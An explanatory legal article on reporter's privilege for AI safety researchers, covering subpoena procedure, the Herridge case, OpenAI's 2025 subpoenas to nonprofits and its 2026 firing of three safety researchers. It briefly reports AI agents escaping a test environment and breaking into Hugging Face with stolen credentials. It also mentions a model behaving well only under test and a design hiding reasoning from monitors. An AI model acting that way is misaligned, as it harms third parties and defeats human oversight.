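# Whether Reporter's Privilege Protects AI Safety Researchers and Their Confidential Sources

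## What reporter's privilege is and why AI researchers ask about it

Reporter's privilege is a right to refuse a legal demand for the identity of a confidential source or for unpublished material. In the United States, anyone who holds evidence relevant to a court case must normally provide it, even if they aren't involved in the dispute, and a judge can punish those who refuse. A privilege is an exception to that duty. Roll Call (2024) compared reporter's privilege to the privileges for lawyers and their clients and for doctors and their patients. In most courts it is weaker than lawyer-client privilege because it is qualified, meaning a judge may override it when the other side's need for the information is great enough.

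Most people who have claimed reporter's privilege worked for newspapers or broadcasters. But many of the outsiders who now monitor AI companies are not journalists in the ordinary sense, and some of them receive information in confidence.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes that a model failed a safety test and that her managers released it anyway. She tells someone outside the company and asks them to keep her name secret. The engineer is the source, a term that also covers former employees, and the person or organisation she tells is the recipient. Such conversations happen. OpenAI, which sent subpoenas to nonprofit critics in 2025, fired three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company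 information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). If the engineer's employer goes to court to find out who talked, it has an obvious reason to question the recipient.

### A subpoena from service to contempt

The employer would use a third-party subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the case. It would sue the engineer, or an unnamed defendant it believes to be an employee, and then demand the recipient's messages and testimony as evidence.

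No judge has to approve the demand first. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois publishes as *Rule 45. Subpoena*, lets a lawyer in the case issue and sign it. (State courts have their own versions of the rule.) Any adult who is not a party can then serve it by delivering a copy to the person named. If the company wants testimony, it must also pay one day's attendance fee and mileage, which is all the money the recipient is sure to get at this stage. The lawyer has a duty to avoid imposing undue burden or expense. A court can enforce that duty with sanctions, which may include the recipient's lost earnings and legal fees, but someone has to persuade a judge that the lawyer breached it.

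The least expensive way to respond to a subpoena for documents is to send a written objection to the company's lawyer, not the court, within 14 days of service or by the compliance date, whichever is earlier. The objection can be very simple. When a musicians' union subpoenaed a film company called Skodam in 2014, Skodam's lawyer sent a letter objecting that the demand gave too little time, cost too much to meet and covered irrelevant documents, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2015). A recipient who relies on a privilege must also claim it expressly and describe what they are withholding, in enough detail for the other side to assess the claim but without revealing the protected content. This is risky when there is only one source, because an employer with good access logs might be able to identify them from a list of dated messages.

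Once the objection arrives, the recipient doesn't have to comply unless a court orders it, as the law firm Potter Anderson explains in *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*. The recipient may have paid for little more than a letter by this point, but the company must now pay its lawyers to file and argue a motion to compel, a request that the court order the recipient to comply.

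The written objection works only for documents and other physical or electronic material. In the federal courts of the Fourth Circuit (Maryland to South Carolina), a person subpoenaed to testify must instead file a motion to quash, which asks the court to cancel the subpoena, according to a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a nonprofit that gives journalists free legal help. So if the company only wants the recipient to testify about who a source is, the recipient has to go to court first, at their own expense. The judge must quash a subpoena that demands privileged matter, provided no exception or waiver applies, so it matters a great deal whether the recipient has a privilege at all.

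If the recipient has objected and the judge orders production anyway, the order must protect a non-party from significant expense. The non-party still bears some of the cost unless the court quashes the whole subpoena, according to another law firm's guide, Troutman's *Does Rule 45 Protect Nonparties From Undue Burden?* Material published by the U.S. Courts describes a 2006 decision in North Carolina that refused reimbursement to a non-party who had objected and then complied voluntarily, though it did allow for recovering legal fees spent on opposing a motion to compel, under a different rule. Most of these protections cover the cost of complying, meaning the hours spent searching and copying files, so they do little for a recipient who never intends to comply.

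A court can hold a person who disobeys the order in contempt and fine or jail them. The case of Catherine Herridge is an example. In 2017 Herridge, then at Fox News, reported on an FBI investigation of Yanping Chen, a Chinese American scientist whom prosecutors never charged. Chen sued the FBI and other agencies under the Privacy Act, which restricts what the government may disclose about individuals. To win damages, she wanted to find out who had leaked her file. She questioned 18 current and former government employees under oath and collected declarations from 22 government personnel without learning who it was, according to Judge Katsas's appeals court opinion in *Chen v. FBI* (2025). She then sought the source's identity from Herridge.

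The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a database of incidents involving journalists, gives the dates in the case. Chen subpoenaed Herridge on June 16, 2022, and Herridge's lawyer moved to quash on August 1. On August 1, 2023, the judge, Christopher Cooper, threw out the demand for documents but ordered Herridge to testify. (Two Fox producers with similar subpoenas got out of theirs by giving sworn statements.) Herridge tried to appeal immediately, but the courts told her she would first have to disobey the order and be held in contempt, so in September 2023 she met with Chen's lawyers and refused to answer. In February 2024 Cooper held her in contempt and fined her $800 for each day she stayed silent, but suspended the fine while she appealed.

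She lost that appeal in September 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court refused to keep the fine on hold, as Whitehurst and Tucker (2026) reported in *Supreme Court declines to halt $800-a-day fine for ex-Fox News reporter*. Chen's lawyers said the leaker's identity was key to proving that the government had broken the law, and a person harmed by an illegal leak does have few other ways to prove it. Also in July, Chen asked the trial court to raise the fine and bar Herridge from accepting outside help to pay it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's case history, *Chen v. FBI* (2024). On August 7 the court ruled instead that Herridge need not pay while she sought Supreme Court review. She was still waiting in late November, when Raw Story's *‘Outrageous’* (2026) reported that the justices could announce as early as December whether they would hear the case.

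That is more than four years of litigation over one name, and Herridge worked for a national broadcaster when she published the stories. A newsletter writer has no employer to help with the legal bills. Some professional journalists also lack this help. In August 2026, the Freedom of the Press Foundation complained in *Release sealed documents in Herridge reporter's privilege case* that publishers were shifting legal costs onto freelancers by contract.

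### Privileges, promises, contracts and whistleblower laws

A promise of confidentiality between a source and a recipient doesn't bind a court. Herridge was held in contempt for keeping hers. The promise has legal force mainly against a recipient who chooses to break it. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop a source from suing newspapers that had printed his name after promising not to.

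A non-disclosure agreement between a source and her employer restricts what she may say and gives the employer grounds to sue her. If the employer sues, it can subpoena the person who received the information. A recipient who never signed the agreement has no obligations under it, but cannot refuse to testify for that reason.

Whistleblower laws protect the source by forbidding retaliation against workers who report specified matters to specified recipients, often a government agency. An engineer covered by such a law may have a remedy if her employer fires her for reporting. The law may not protect her if she told a blogger instead of a listed agency, and it ordinarily gives the blogger no right to refuse to testify in court.

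Reporter's privilege usually belongs to the recipient, whereas the privilege between lawyer and client belongs to the client, who can hold the lawyer to it. If the recipient decides to answer the subpoena, the engineer may have a claim for a broken promise, but she generally cannot invoke the recipient's privilege to keep her name out. The recipient can also lose the privilege through carelessness. In 2007, New Jersey's highest court ruled that a newspaper reporter had given up his protection under state law by discussing his source with a prosecutor's office. The engineer therefore depends on the recipient to defend the privilege, perhaps at ruinous expense.

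### Two origins and no federal statute

One of the two forms of US reporter's privilege is the First Amendment privilege. Many federal courts derive it from the amendment's ban on Congress abridging the freedom of speech or of the press, though the text does not mention sources. The federal appeals court in Washington recognised it for civil cases in 1981, even though the Supreme Court had ruled against reporters in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972). Under the Washington court's rule, as Katsas restated it, the most important factors are whether the information is crucial to the case and whether the person demanding it has exhausted every reasonable alternative. Herridge did not dispute on appeal that Chen had met both conditions. She argued that the court should also weigh the public value of her reporting, but the judges held that precedent did not allow them to rule for her on that ground.

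Reporter's privilege also comes from state law. A shield law is a statute or state constitutional provision that grants the privilege and defines who has it. Forty-nine states and the District of Columbia have shield laws or equivalents that their courts recognise, according to a Freedom of the Press Foundation statement quoted by the Free Speech Center; Wyoming is the exception. These laws differ widely. Herridge gave the appeals court a chart of them to show a national consensus, but Katsas concluded from it that there was none. He declined to create a broader privilege through judge-made federal law.

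The type of claim, as well as the court, determines which of the two applies. In a federal civil case, state privilege law governs claims that rest on state law, and federal privilege law governs the rest. If a company sues its engineer in federal court only for breach of contract, the recipient may therefore be able to invoke a state shield law. If it sues under the federal trade secrets statute, the recipient will probably have to rely on the First Amendment.

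Congress has never passed a federal shield law. The latest attempt, the PRESS Act, would bar federal agencies and courts, with some exceptions, from forcing journalists or their technology providers to identify sources. The Reporters Committee's vice president of policy told members of Congress in February 2026 that the bill had passed the House without objection in two consecutive Congresses (Rottman, 2026, *Testimony of Gabe Rottman*). It stalled in the Senate, and on November 6, 2026, the Freedom of the Press Foundation was still asking lawmakers to pass it (*New Congress must prioritize press freedom*). Under President Biden, a Justice Department policy partly filled the gap by barring the department's lawyers from using subpoenas against journalists engaged in newsgathering. That policy never restrained private companies, and Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded it in 2025.

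### The people an AI employee might tell

Of the possible recipients outside the established press, newsletter writers and bloggers look most like reporters. They publish regularly to the public, usually without an editor or a legal department. Herridge herself is now an independent journalist, which shows how small the difference between independent writers and the established press can be.

An advocacy group also publishes, but it gathers information to change something, such as a bill, a regulator's decision or a company's conduct. It publishes some of what it learns in reports and shares some in private meetings with legislators. An academic publishes too, but more slowly, and the engineer's account may become one of many anonymised interviews in a paper that comes out a year later. Independent safety researchers work outside companies and universities, often on grants. They test models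 or study how AI systems could cause harm, and they might post a finding on a public forum or send it privately to the developer.

A contracted evaluator is an outside organisation that tests or inspects an AI company under an agreement with it. Talking to the company's engineers is part of the evaluator's job, so it can be hard to tell a leak from an ordinary working conversation. The evaluator will also generally have signed confidentiality terms of its own, which the others may not have done.

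The engineer might go to a researcher instead of a newspaper because the researcher has the technical skill to assess her claim. If she worries that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, she needs someone who can tell a real finding from a bug in the test harness, and a specialist may see in an hour what a general reporter would need weeks to check. She also may not want a story published. A front-page article starts a hunt for the leaker and may embarrass colleagues she respects, whereas a researcher could reproduce the problem independently and raise it with the company without mentioning her. Or she may already know the researcher.

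But her wish to avoid publicity creates a legal problem. Several federal courts apply an intent-to-publish test, under which a person can claim the First Amendment privilege only if they meant to inform the public when they began gathering the information. A recipient whom the engineer chooses because they will keep the matter quiet may fail this test and be unable to keep her name out of court.

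How much any of these recipients can protect her depends on who may claim the privilege, how strong it is, and what it leaves exposed even when it holds. The courts accepted that Herridge had a privilege and ordered her to talk anyway. Even if the recipient stays silent, the employer still has its own logs, and federal investigators can sometimes get a reporter's records from phone and email companies without the reporter knowing. They can also search a reporter's devices before the reporter has a chance to object in court. In January 2026, as Rottman described, FBI agents with a warrant took a *Washington Post* reporter's phone and laptops, among other devices, which together held her communications with more than 1,000 sources. A judge told the government to stop looking at the material a week later.

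## When AI employees talked to outside researchers: the 2025 subpoenas and the 2026 firings

In August 2025 OpenAI was serving third-party subpoenas on nonprofits that had criticised it. It was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and now runs a rival AI company. Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring into a for-profit business. By October at least seven groups had disclosed receiving subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). They included The Midas Project, Encode, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō and the Future of Life Institute, none of which is a news organisation.

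### What OpenAI asked the nonprofits for

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors the conduct of AI companies, had only one employee in 2025, its founder, Tyler Johnston. With another nonprofit, the Tech Oversight Project, it had released *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI changed from a little-known nonprofit into a large commercial company. *The OpenAI Files* drew partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and others close to the company. The Midas Project had also organised an open letter asking OpenAI to be more transparent about its restructuring. The letter had more than 10,000 signatures, and the group held private information about the signatories.

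So Johnston was the kind of recipient that concerns AI employees, someone outside the press who had promised confidentiality to people who knew the company and then published what he learned. On August 19 a process server knocked on his door. Johnston was travelling, so his roommate texted him, and two 15-page subpoenas eventually came by email, one for the group and one for Johnston personally.

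OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had funded The Midas Project, who every other funder was, and when and how much each had given. It also wanted all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston said in a later interview that OpenAI was asking about every former employee he had spoken to and what he had told them.

A request that broad covers sources even if it doesn't mention them. If a former employee had told Johnston how OpenAI's leaders planned the restructuring, Johnston's notes of the conversation would have been documents about OpenAI's structure, and he would have had to hand them over to comply in full.

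*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's subpoenas arrived in early August. Encode, a policy group with three people at the time, had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. Again, one subpoena was for the group and one was for an individual, its general counsel Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home during dinner. OpenAI asked for all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on the company. *OpenAI #15*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Calvin said that OpenAI had also demanded his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode responded with an objection.

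Several of the other demands went well beyond Musk. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for everything it had on two more California bills: SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. OpenAI asked the San Francisco Foundation, a charitable funder, about Mark Zuckerberg and Meta as well as Musk, and requested all its information on OpenAI's structure and governance. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, called it a fishing expedition. OpenAI subpoenaed Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, in August, and the institute received its own subpoena on October 2.

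### OpenAI's reason and how the demands fared

OpenAI said that its critics might be working with Musk or taking his money. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit and that Encode had entered the dispute by filing an amicus brief, a non-party's argument to the court. Kwon later added that the other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin and that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted transparency about who funded the groups and whether those backers held stakes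 in its competitors.

Part of this was reasonable. If Musk had secretly paid for a campaign against the restructuring, that would have helped OpenAI argue that he was suing as a competitor. And a group that files a brief in someone else's lawsuit should expect questions about who paid for the brief.

But the groups could answer the question about Musk briefly. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Johnston told Field that he wouldn't have minded being asked, though OpenAI could have found in his group's public tax filing that it brought in less than $75,000 the year before. Bell said that her foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk. Even if OpenAI had good reason to distrust these answers, it could have checked them against the groups' financial records. It is hard to see why it also needed Encode's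 messages about a state bill, or Johnston's conversations with former OpenAI employees.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubted that even the funding question was relevant to Musk's lawsuit, because the supposed links were so speculative. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, posted that "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his career by writing it.

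The court had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire the company and his past plans for it. In August 2025 a judge in the case said the court was reconsidering that permission after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain under it. The judge's concern was the scope of the requests, which would apply to any non-party's files, whether or not they contained confidential interviews.

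The demands were costly even for groups that resisted them. Grimmelmann pointed out that a recipient that complies must pay for extensive searches of its records, and one that moves to quash must pay lawyers to fight OpenAI. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A bill of that size could have used up a large part of The Midas Project's income for a year. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoenas arrived, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The difficulty of getting insurance may be the most lasting damage, because an uninsured watchdog has to treat another subpoena from any company as a threat to its existence, and its sources have to consider whether it can afford to protect them.

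As of October 2025, Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. He had found a lawyer, talked to other recipients and learned that legal professionals considered the requests unreasonable. The complaints in Field's account are about breadth, relevance and expense. Nobody quoted there claims reporter's privilege, or the associational privilege that can protect a group's donors and internal communications. An objection to breadth is easier to make, because the recipient doesn't have to prove that it resembles a news organization and can make the same argument about a funding spreadsheet as about an interview.

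But the company can answer an objection to a subpoena's breadth by asking for less. If OpenAI had wanted only the names of the former employees who contributed to *The OpenAI Files*, it could have asked for them in a one-sentence subpoena, and Johnston would then have needed a privilege to withhold them.

### The search for a leak inside OpenAI

A year later OpenAI was investigating its own staff. In July 2026 the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to conduct an independent audit. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, six days of access. Critics complained that METR's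 access was too limited. METR published a detailed report in late August.

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact during that audit. Before METR's report came out, he had spent part of the summer talking to outsiders about a serious security failure because OpenAI had told him to. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

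On September 1 the technology publication *The Information* ran an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning steps less visible to humans. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read those steps for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. They call how well this works "monitorability". A design that hides the steps removes one of the few ways to see what a model is planning, so the article mattered to people who work on safety. OpenAI treated it as a possible leak of its internal designs and tried to trace the source.

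Most details of what happened next come from the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). In September OpenAI's security team called Korbak, Wang and Balesni into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. It found that some of the chats used disappearing messages, a setting that deletes each message after a chosen time.

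That setting is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Someone who leaks trade secrets would probably turn it on, but so would a security-conscious person who doesn't want to keep old conversations on a phone. Where it had already deleted the messages, OpenAI's investigators could learn whom an employee had talked to, but not what either person had said.

OpenAI had reasons to worry about its secrets. Weeks earlier, police had arrested a Saudi engineer at the company for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. OpenAI had already fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

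### The dismissals and the two accounts of them

The *Journal* first reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026. OpenAI told the paper that the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work depends on. OpenAI did not say what the information was. Nolan relayed a *Bloomberg* report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

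A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They denied that they were behind the Astra article and said they did not know who was. In their defence, they said the article had undermined their work towards an agreement between companies to limit models that humans cannot monitor. This is plausible, since rivals are less likely to negotiate openly with people they suspect of talking to reporters. But an investigator could have concluded from the same facts that the three were behind the article, because it publicised a danger they had campaigned about.

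They also said they believed none of them had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. But their explanations differ, and so do the reasons each reported for being fired.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The letter admits that the rules for the audit were unsettled, because OpenAI was writing its policies during the investigation, but maintains that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

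Balesni had been discussing monitorability with people at other companies. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, he checked in with his managers throughout, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He said publicly that OpenAI fired him for talking too much to outside safety organisations.

By Wang's account, her case had nothing to do with outsiders. OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT had not done so. She said she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

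OpenAI responded on October 9 that the three had committed a "breach of trust" by violating clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It still gave no specifics and did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

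These accounts are surprisingly compatible. Balesni says he removed the sensitive parts of what he shared, so he did share something, and he and OpenAI could honestly disagree about whether the rest was confidential. Korbak could have followed the norms of a fast-moving audit and still broken a written policy. OpenAI's statement that the policies were clear conflicts most directly with the letter, and the company could do most to settle the matter by publishing the rules that applied in August. Until it publishes them or produces evidence of what information left the company, outsiders cannot tell whether the three leaked anything.

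### The reaction in Congress and elsewhere

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded within a day that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. One campaigner told Common Dreams (*'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, 2026) that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was calling for slower AI development while allegedly dismissing the people he had hired to keep the public safe.

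Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said he had no firm opinion on the firings because he didn't know what the three had shared or with whom. But he knew of no law that protects an employee who shares information with an outside safety group rather than with the government or someone inside the company, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan agreed that whistleblower law was unlikely to cover the three on the facts then known.

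Twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman on October 29. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Their 11 sets of questions included what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested answers by November 13. If OpenAI replied, its answer drew little press attention.

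The lawmakers criticised OpenAI for firing people who had shared information with an outside safety group, but the three fired researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. If that is true, they are not whistleblowers in the usual sense, and OpenAI punished them for ordinary work.

More usefully, the letter described what can happen when employees raise a problem internally. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from the *New York Times* and complained that OpenAI had left it out when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31. Employees whose warnings get such a response from executives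 may well consider telling someone else.

Korbak and colleagues worried that she would keep quiet after the firings. They wrote that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for sudden dismissal the next, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. They asked the company to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access. A chilling effect is very difficult to measure, and fired employees have a motive to claim one. Still, OpenAI could set clear rules without conceding anything about the three employees, and doing so would also help it enforce its policies against people who really do leak.

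### Asking the recipient and asking the employee

OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas went to people who had received information, so their sources' anonymity depended on what those people could refuse to disclose. This was a fairly easy case for reporter's privilege. OpenAI said it wanted to know about funding, and a court could have ordered them to disclose that without exposing any interviews. If so, OpenAI had little need for the names of Johnston's sources, and a court would have weighed that against OpenAI when deciding whether to override a qualified privilege.

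A company that sues over a leak would have a much stronger argument, because it would be in nearly the same position as Yanping Chen, who won a court order against Catherine Herridge.

Some of the 2025 subpoena recipients would also have had a stronger claim to the privilege than others. Johnston collected confidential interviews and published a report based on them, which is close to what reporters do. If Encode's conversations with former employees were part of its work on SB 53, Calvin would have had more trouble showing that he began them to inform the public. The former employees may have seen no difference between talking to Johnston's group and talking to Encode.

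In 2026 OpenAI reportedly went directly to its employees. Reporter's privilege works only against legal demands, and an employer that asks an employee to unlock a phone isn't making one. Greenblatt had no subpoena to object to, and there was no judge to decide whether OpenAI's questions were too broad. Even the strongest reporter's privilege would not have stopped OpenAI from seeing the chats on the other person's phone.

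If one of these disputes reached a court, either side could subpoena Greenblatt to testify. Disappearing messages are deleted from both phones, so the best remaining evidence of their contents might be the memories of the people who wrote them. To refuse, Greenblatt would have to establish a privilege, which would be difficult under the intent-to-publish test if he had never planned to write about the conversations. He might also choose not to claim one, since his testimony would help the three researchers if their account is accurate.

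## How strong the First Amendment privilege is

If a company subpoenaed Tyler Johnston for his sources' names and he invoked the First Amendment privilege, a federal judge would have to start from *Branzburg v. Hayes*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter's Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026), that is the only case in which the Supreme Court has ruled on whether reporters can refuse to testify about their sources, and it ruled against them. Lower courts later created the privilege by reading that decision narrowly, so the privilege's strength depends heavily on which court hears the case and who wants the information.

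### The reporters who lost in 1972

The Court decided three reporters' cases together. Paul Branzburg of the Louisville *Courier-Journal* had written an article about watching two people make hashish, whom he had promised not to name. Paul Pappas, a television journalist in Massachusetts, had spent about three hours inside a Black Panther office after agreeing to report only on a police raid, if one happened. The police never came, so he ran no story. Earl Caldwell covered the Black Panthers in California for the *New York Times*. All three received orders to testify before grand juries. A grand jury is a group of citizens that meets in secret to decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge someone, and it can summon almost anybody.

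Justice Byron White wrote for a majority of five that the First Amendment gave the reporters no right to refuse to testify. He reasoned that reporters have to obey laws that apply to everyone, and that everyone has to tell a grand jury what they know about a crime. White accepted that some sources might stop talking. But he saw too little evidence that the public would lose much news, and noted that the American press had flourished without such a privilege since the country's founding. He also worried that judges would have to decide who counts as a journalist. He left Congress and the states free to create a privilege, and said that a grand jury investigation conducted in bad faith would raise different issues.

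White was asking for evidence that may be impossible to collect, since nobody can count the stories that went unwritten because sources were afraid to talk. Justice Potter Stewart made roughly this objection in his dissent, which two other justices joined. Before the government could question a reporter, he would have required it to show that there was probable cause to believe the reporter had information clearly relevant to a specific crime, that it could not get the information in a way that did less harm to First Amendment rights, and that it had a compelling need for the information. Justice William Douglas dissented separately and wanted absolute protection.

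Justice Lewis Powell gave White his fifth vote but wrote a short concurrence. He thought a reporter might still be able to refuse to testify if the testimony had only a "remote and tenuous" connection to the investigation, or if law enforcement had no legitimate need for it. He thought judges should balance the interests in each case. Stewart called this opinion "enigmatic", and lawyers have argued about it ever since.

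### How lower courts found a privilege in *Branzburg*

Some lower courts reasoned that five of the nine justices seemed to favour some protection, since four dissented and Powell wanted case-by-case balancing. This argument is weak because Powell joined White's opinion in full, and a justice who does that can't usually change the opinion's meaning with a short concurrence. Also, if Powell's opinion controlled, it would be odd for lower courts to give reporters the least protection before grand juries, since that was the setting he was writing about.

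A more convincing argument is that *Branzburg* was about grand juries, and White gave great weight to their role in investigating crime. A private lawsuit isn't a criminal investigation, so there is less reason to force a reporter to talk. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, relied on this difference when it recognised the privilege in civil cases in *Zerilli v. Smith* (1981).

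Most of the other regional appeals courts, known as circuits, have also accepted a qualified privilege. The Congressional Research Service lists the Second, Third, Fourth, Fifth, Ninth, Tenth, Eleventh and D.C. Circuits, whose territory includes New York, California, Texas and Florida. Some recognise the privilege only in civil cases, and others recognise it in criminal cases too. Under a minority view, *Branzburg* rules out the privilege altogether. The Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio and Michigan, refused to recognise it in a grand jury case in 1987.

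The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, is the best-known court to doubt the privilege. In *McKevitt v. Pallasch* (2003), a man on trial in Ireland for directing terrorism wanted the tapes of interviews that American journalists had recorded with the main witness against him. Judge Richard Posner refused to delay an order to hand over the tapes. He complained that some courts had ignored *Branzburg* and others had treated it as creating the privilege it denied. In his view, a judge should ask whether a subpoena to a journalist is reasonable in the circumstances, as with any other subpoena. But the witness's identity was already known and the witness didn't object to the release, so Posner didn't have to decide what happens when a reporter has promised to keep a name secret.

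This division could affect AI researchers in an arbitrary way. Under Rule 45, the court that rules on a motion to quash is normally the one in the district where the recipient must comply, usually near their home or workplace. If an engineer in San Francisco told the same thing to a researcher in Berkeley and another in Chicago, the Berkeley researcher would argue under Ninth Circuit law, which accepts the privilege, and the Chicago researcher would have to deal with *McKevitt*. (A judge can sometimes transfer the dispute to the court that is hearing the lawsuit.)

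### The questions a judge asks in a civil case

In *Zerilli*, men whom the government suspected of organised crime sued the Justice Department for leaking transcripts of secret recordings to the *Detroit News*, and wanted the newspaper to reveal its sources. The D.C. Circuit refused to make it do so because the men had not questioned Justice Department employees whose names they already had. The judges noted that it might be reasonable to require even 60 depositions (interviews under oath before trial) first.

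The main Ninth Circuit case is *Shoen v. Shoen* (1995), called Shoen II because the same dispute had reached the court two years earlier. The court held that a person demanding even non-confidential material must show that they have exhausted all reasonable alternatives, that the material doesn't merely repeat other evidence, and that it is clearly relevant to an important issue. A chance that it will be relevant is not enough. Two sons of the founder of U-Haul, the truck rental company, were suing their father for defamation and wanted an author's interviews with him. He was not a confidential source. The sons lost the earlier appeal because they had not yet questioned him under oath. After questioning him, they lost again because they had not shown that the interviews would add anything clearly relevant to the evidence they had.

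Suppose an AI company is suing over a leak and has subpoenaed a researcher who qualifies for the privilege. A judge applying these cases would ask roughly the following questions:

1. Does the company have a serious claim? If it would lose whatever the researcher said, there is no good reason to make the researcher say it.
2. Is the name crucial to that claim? It probably is if the company is suing an unidentified leaker. If the company has already sued the engineer and recovered her messages, the researcher's testimony may only confirm what it can prove without it.
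3. Has the company tried every other reasonable way to find out?
4. Is the researcher a party to the lawsuit? In *Zerilli* the judges thought that disclosure was somewhat easier to justify when a journalist is a defendant, as in a libel case, and could escape liability by staying silent.
5. Does the public interest in protecting the researcher's sources outweigh the company's interest in its lawsuit? Some judges would weigh this separately, but the D.C. Circuit does not once the company has shown that the name is crucial and that it has exhausted the alternatives.

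The requirement to look elsewhere first usually gives a reporter the most protection. Courts decided *Zerilli* and the first *Shoen* appeal on that ground. But when a leak comes from inside a company, looking elsewhere means questioning the company's own staff and searching its own logs. So the rule that keeps the researcher out of court also gives the company a reason to search for the engineer internally. A company can do this far more easily than Yanping Chen, who had to depose government employees one at a time. If OpenAI sued over the Astra article, it could cite its reported interviews and phone checks in September 2026 as evidence that it had looked elsewhere first.

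### What Herridge asked the courts to change

Catherine Herridge had conceded that her source's name was crucial to Chen's case and that Chen had exhausted other ways to learn it, so her lawyers needed another reason to uphold the privilege. They argued, among other things, that Chen's claim was frivolous because most of her losses came from the Defense Department's decision to stop funding students at her university, and because almost all of Herridge's reporting came from sources the Privacy Act didn't cover.

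Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that a frivolous claim would not justify overriding the privilege, but he didn't think this one was frivolous. Katsas (2025) pointed out in *Yanping Chen v. FBI* that "most" is not all, since Fox had published family photographs that the FBI seized from Chen's home, and Chen could plausibly say that those came from an illegal disclosure. At most, Herridge had shown that Chen might win only a small sum. An AI company with a weak but arguable trade secrets claim could therefore probably show that its claim isn't frivolous.

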